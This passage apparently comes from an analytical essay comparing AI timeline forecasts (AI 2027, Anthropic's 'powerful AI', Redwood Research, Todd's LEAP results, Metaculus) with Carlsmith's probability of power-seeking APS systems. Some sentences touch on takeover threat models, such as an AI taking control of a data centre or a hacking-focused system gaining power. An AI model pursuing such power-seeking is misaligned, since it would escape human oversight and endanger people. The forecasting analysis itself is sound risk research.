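The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so a mistake in either would move more than one of the dates. METR also said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3x to 3x, and a speed-up of 1.3x would leave much less to explain. The authors published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and couldn't establish why their earlier model had gone wrong. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google DeepMind and Anthropic may really differ, or they and METR may be measuring different things.

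The group has also checked the original scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent in July and to 70 to 90 percent in August. By November, on METR's estimate, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

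### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast was earlier than any of these. In March 2025 it told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of such a system can run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Each copy can do anything a person can do through a computer and works on its own for days or weeks.

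Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's leaders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company's view was still much the same. In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives Anthropic's forecast about a 6 percent chance of coming true. Redwood tried to make the forecast testable by listing what powerful AI should be able to do: automate AI research almost completely, do nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood counts the forecast as wrong if AI clearly can't do any of this by the start of July 2027.

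Redwood then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. To meet that date, AI would have to make research engineers about five times faster by September 2026, automate research engineering by December 2026, and automate AI research by February 2027. But if METR's trend continued, AI at the end of 2026 would complete 16-hour software tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Redwood thought this was a long way from replacing engineers, and that real work inside a company would be harder for AI than METR's tasks.

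Redwood considered several reasons why progress might be faster than the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but Redwood expected a large effect only once AI was more capable. A breakthrough could also help, but those big enough to break the trend seemed to happen about once a decade. Redwood was more sympathetic to the argument that AI had gone from almost useless to fairly good at independent software work in a year and a half, and might get the rest of the way in another year and a half.

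Progress was faster than the trend predicted. In January, Cotra had forecast that the 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the best earlier model, although the uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Redwood Research also changed its expectations, and its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time on some software tasks that take people years or even decades. These tasks need few new ideas and are easy to check. For 90 percent reliability, Redwood expected the limit to be tasks that take people hours or days.

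This makes Redwood's 6 percent look somewhat low, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was right. How close events have come to Redwood's hypothetical schedule depends on which estimate of uplift is right. The schedule had engineers working nearly three times faster in June and five times faster in September. Anthropic's staff reported exceeding the June figure in April, but Kokotajlo's estimate for August was only two. Even after their November revision, the AI Futures authors gave TED-AI, which is similar to powerful AI, at most a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 25 percent chance by 2027 of AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

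Redwood was sceptical of one early date, but it thought AI at least as capable as Anthropic's "powerful AI" was more likely than not within ten years, by about the end of 2035. The constant-rate version of Carlsmith's forecast doesn't reach 50 percent for APS systems, a less demanding standard, until 2053.

### Forecasters who expected less

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now has a panel called LEAP that includes AI experts and superforecasters. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours joined it in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened:

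| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 (most forecasters were lower) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 (well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
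| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to Anthropic's two-year forecast would put powerful AI between early 2027 and early 2031, though the rule may not hold for forecasts that span years.

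Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, according to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (September 2026). If the chance of a solution were the same each year and added up to 50 percent by 2054, the chance of one this soon would have been about 4 percent. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027.

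These misses are a reason to think the superforecasters' 80 percent for APS systems, and especially their 40 percent for AGI, are too low. They are weaker evidence than they may seem, because expecting a test score two years too late would hardly change a forecast for 2070. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Together, these results could support an earlier forecast for APS systems and a roughly unchanged one for transformative AI, in the sense of much faster economic growth.

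On Metaculus, the forecast for "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, a question Carlsmith cited, has risen from 54 percent to 96 percent. The odds have increased about twentyfold, from 1.2:1 to 24:1. If forecasters treated APS systems as the same event, the same increase in odds would raise Carlsmith's 65 percent estimate to over 97 percent. But the question is about passing an exam, and much of the increase may be because AI has become very good at such tests.

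### Which of these dates limits the APS date

None of the milestones has the same three requirements as an APS system. The last column shows whether each forecast provides a floor or a ceiling for the probability of APS systems:

| Milestone and latest forecast | Advanced capabilities | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | Limit on APS systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder: medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Yes, if coding alone confers enough power | Probably, for long projects | Not required | Weak floor |
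| Superhuman AI Researcher: probably 2027 | Yes, in AI research | Almost certainly | Not required | Likely floor |
| TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 | Yes, in nearly everything | Yes | Yes, because strategy is a cognitive task | Floor |
| Powerful AI: late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic), about 6% (Redwood) | Yes, in most fields | Yes, over days or weeks | Not named, but hard to do without | Floor |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 25% by 2027 | Not necessarily better than the best humans | Yes, for many jobs | Not required | Weak floor |
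| LEAP's FrontierMath question: 94% score already reached | Only in solving set problems | Not required | Not required | None |
| Metaculus parity exam: 96% by 2040 | Not required | Not required | Not required | None |

No forecast in the table sets an upper limit on the probability of APS systems by a given date, because a system that excelled only at hacking could be an APS system before AI reached most of these milestones.

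Strategic awareness is the property these milestones most often leave out. It is easy to confuse with situational awareness, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists beside it. A situationally aware system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use, but it could still have a poor idea of what would happen if it took control of a data centre. An AI that designs experiments better than researchers do could also lack that understanding, though an AI trained on so much human writing seems unlikely to know nothing about power.

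TED-AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, including military strategy, politics and planning long projects, so little more is needed for it to count as an APS system. Someone who gives TED-AI a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 should therefore give APS systems a chance of about 65 percent or more by then, and at least as high a chance by 2070.

The assumption about slowdowns can lower this for early dates. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that governments or companies stop the research before TED-AI arrives, and that APS systems don't become feasible in those cases. If the 65 percent applies only when nobody slows down, the minimum before 2028 is

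0.70 × 65% ≈ 46%

For 2070 the correction is much smaller, since the research would have to stay stopped for more than four decades.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have not said how they would answer Carlsmith's question today, but their August forecasts for an Automated Coder allow a rough guess. Lifland gave a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by October 2070. Assuming that APS systems are feasible in 90 percent of the cases where an Automated Coder exists, his figure for APS systems by that date would be at least 81 percent, compared with the 65 percent in his review. By the same calculation, Kokotajlo's figure would be at least 81 percent by April 2030, above the 77 percent he once gave for 2070. Someone who thinks strategic planning is a separate problem from coding would assume a lower number than 90 percent for the share of cases where APS systems are feasible.

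### Whether APS systems are already feasible

OpenAI's computer-checked proof from September 2026 settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that the best mathematicians had failed to answer. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. This is strong evidence that AI can outperform the best humans at some research. Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer significant power includes scientific research in general, but it is less clear that proving theorems alone belongs on the list, or that AI is close to automating any entire task on it.

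Google DeepMind's October report is evidence against full automation of engineering. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure covers only one company and doesn't measure how much the humans did, so a change would count whether an engineer spent a minute choosing between two designs or rewrote half the code.

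Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that existing agents already met many of his conditions for agency, and some commentators think that AGI has arrived. The AI Futures forecasters still treat TED-AI as a future event, so they evidently don't think AGI has arrived by their definition. Todd makes the narrower claim that AI is arguably past human level in mathematics. No one seems to have published a judgment on whether APS systems in particular have arrived.

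People may disagree for a long time about whether an APS system exists. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, expects years of dispute about whether AI could take over from humanity, like the dispute about AGI. APS systems would be slightly easier to judge because they needn't be capable of a takeover, but the terms "significant power" and "reasonably accurate" in their definition are still open to dispute.

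### What feasibility by 2026 would mean for the 2021 forecasts

Suppose that people eventually agree that APS systems were feasible by December 2026. At a constant yearly rate, a forecaster who gave probability P for 2070 would have given this for the first 5.7 of the 49 years:

1 − (1 − P)^(5.7/49)

The table applies this to Wallace's 10 percent, Carlsmith's 65 percent and the 99 percent or more from Anonymous 2. The last two columns are for a reader who initially considered each of the three equally likely to be the right forecast:

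| Forecast for 2070 | Implied chance by December 2026 | Reader's belief in it if APS systems are feasible by now | Reader's belief in it if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 2% | 40% |
| 65% | 11.5% | 21% | 36% |
| 99% | 41.5% | 77% | 24% |

If APS systems are already feasible, that favours the higher forecasts. This outcome is about 3.6 times as likely on the 99 percent forecast as on Carlsmith's, and more than nine times as likely on Carlsmith's as on Wallace's. If they aren't feasible yet, that only mildly favours the lower forecasts, because all three implied a better than even chance that APS systems would not become feasible in the first six years.

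These results depend partly on assuming a constant rate. Kokotajlo gave only 77 percent for 2070, but his 50 percent by 2030 implies about 36 percent by December 2026, almost as much as the 99 percent forecast does. He would deserve far more credit for an early arrival than his 2070 figure suggests. If Carlsmith's probability had followed Cotra's curve for transformative AI, it would be about 6 percent by now, half of what the constant rate gives.

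A single event can't establish whether any of these people was well calibrated. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10 percent likely, for example, happen about 10 percent of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts. Someone who makes a hundred unrelated forecasts at 1.2 percent should expect about one to come true, and this could be Wallace's one. He may also have had a sound reason for his number, such as his doubts about how developers would give AI its goals, and been unlucky.

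Scoring the 2070 answers directly could also reward a high probability regardless of the reasoning behind it. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the timelines premise is true, Wallace scores 0.81, Carlsmith 0.12 and Anonymous 2 at most 0.0001. Anonymous 2 would have by far the best score of the three even if the answer came from a very loose reading of "APS", and someone who answered 100 percent without reading the report would get a perfect score of 0.
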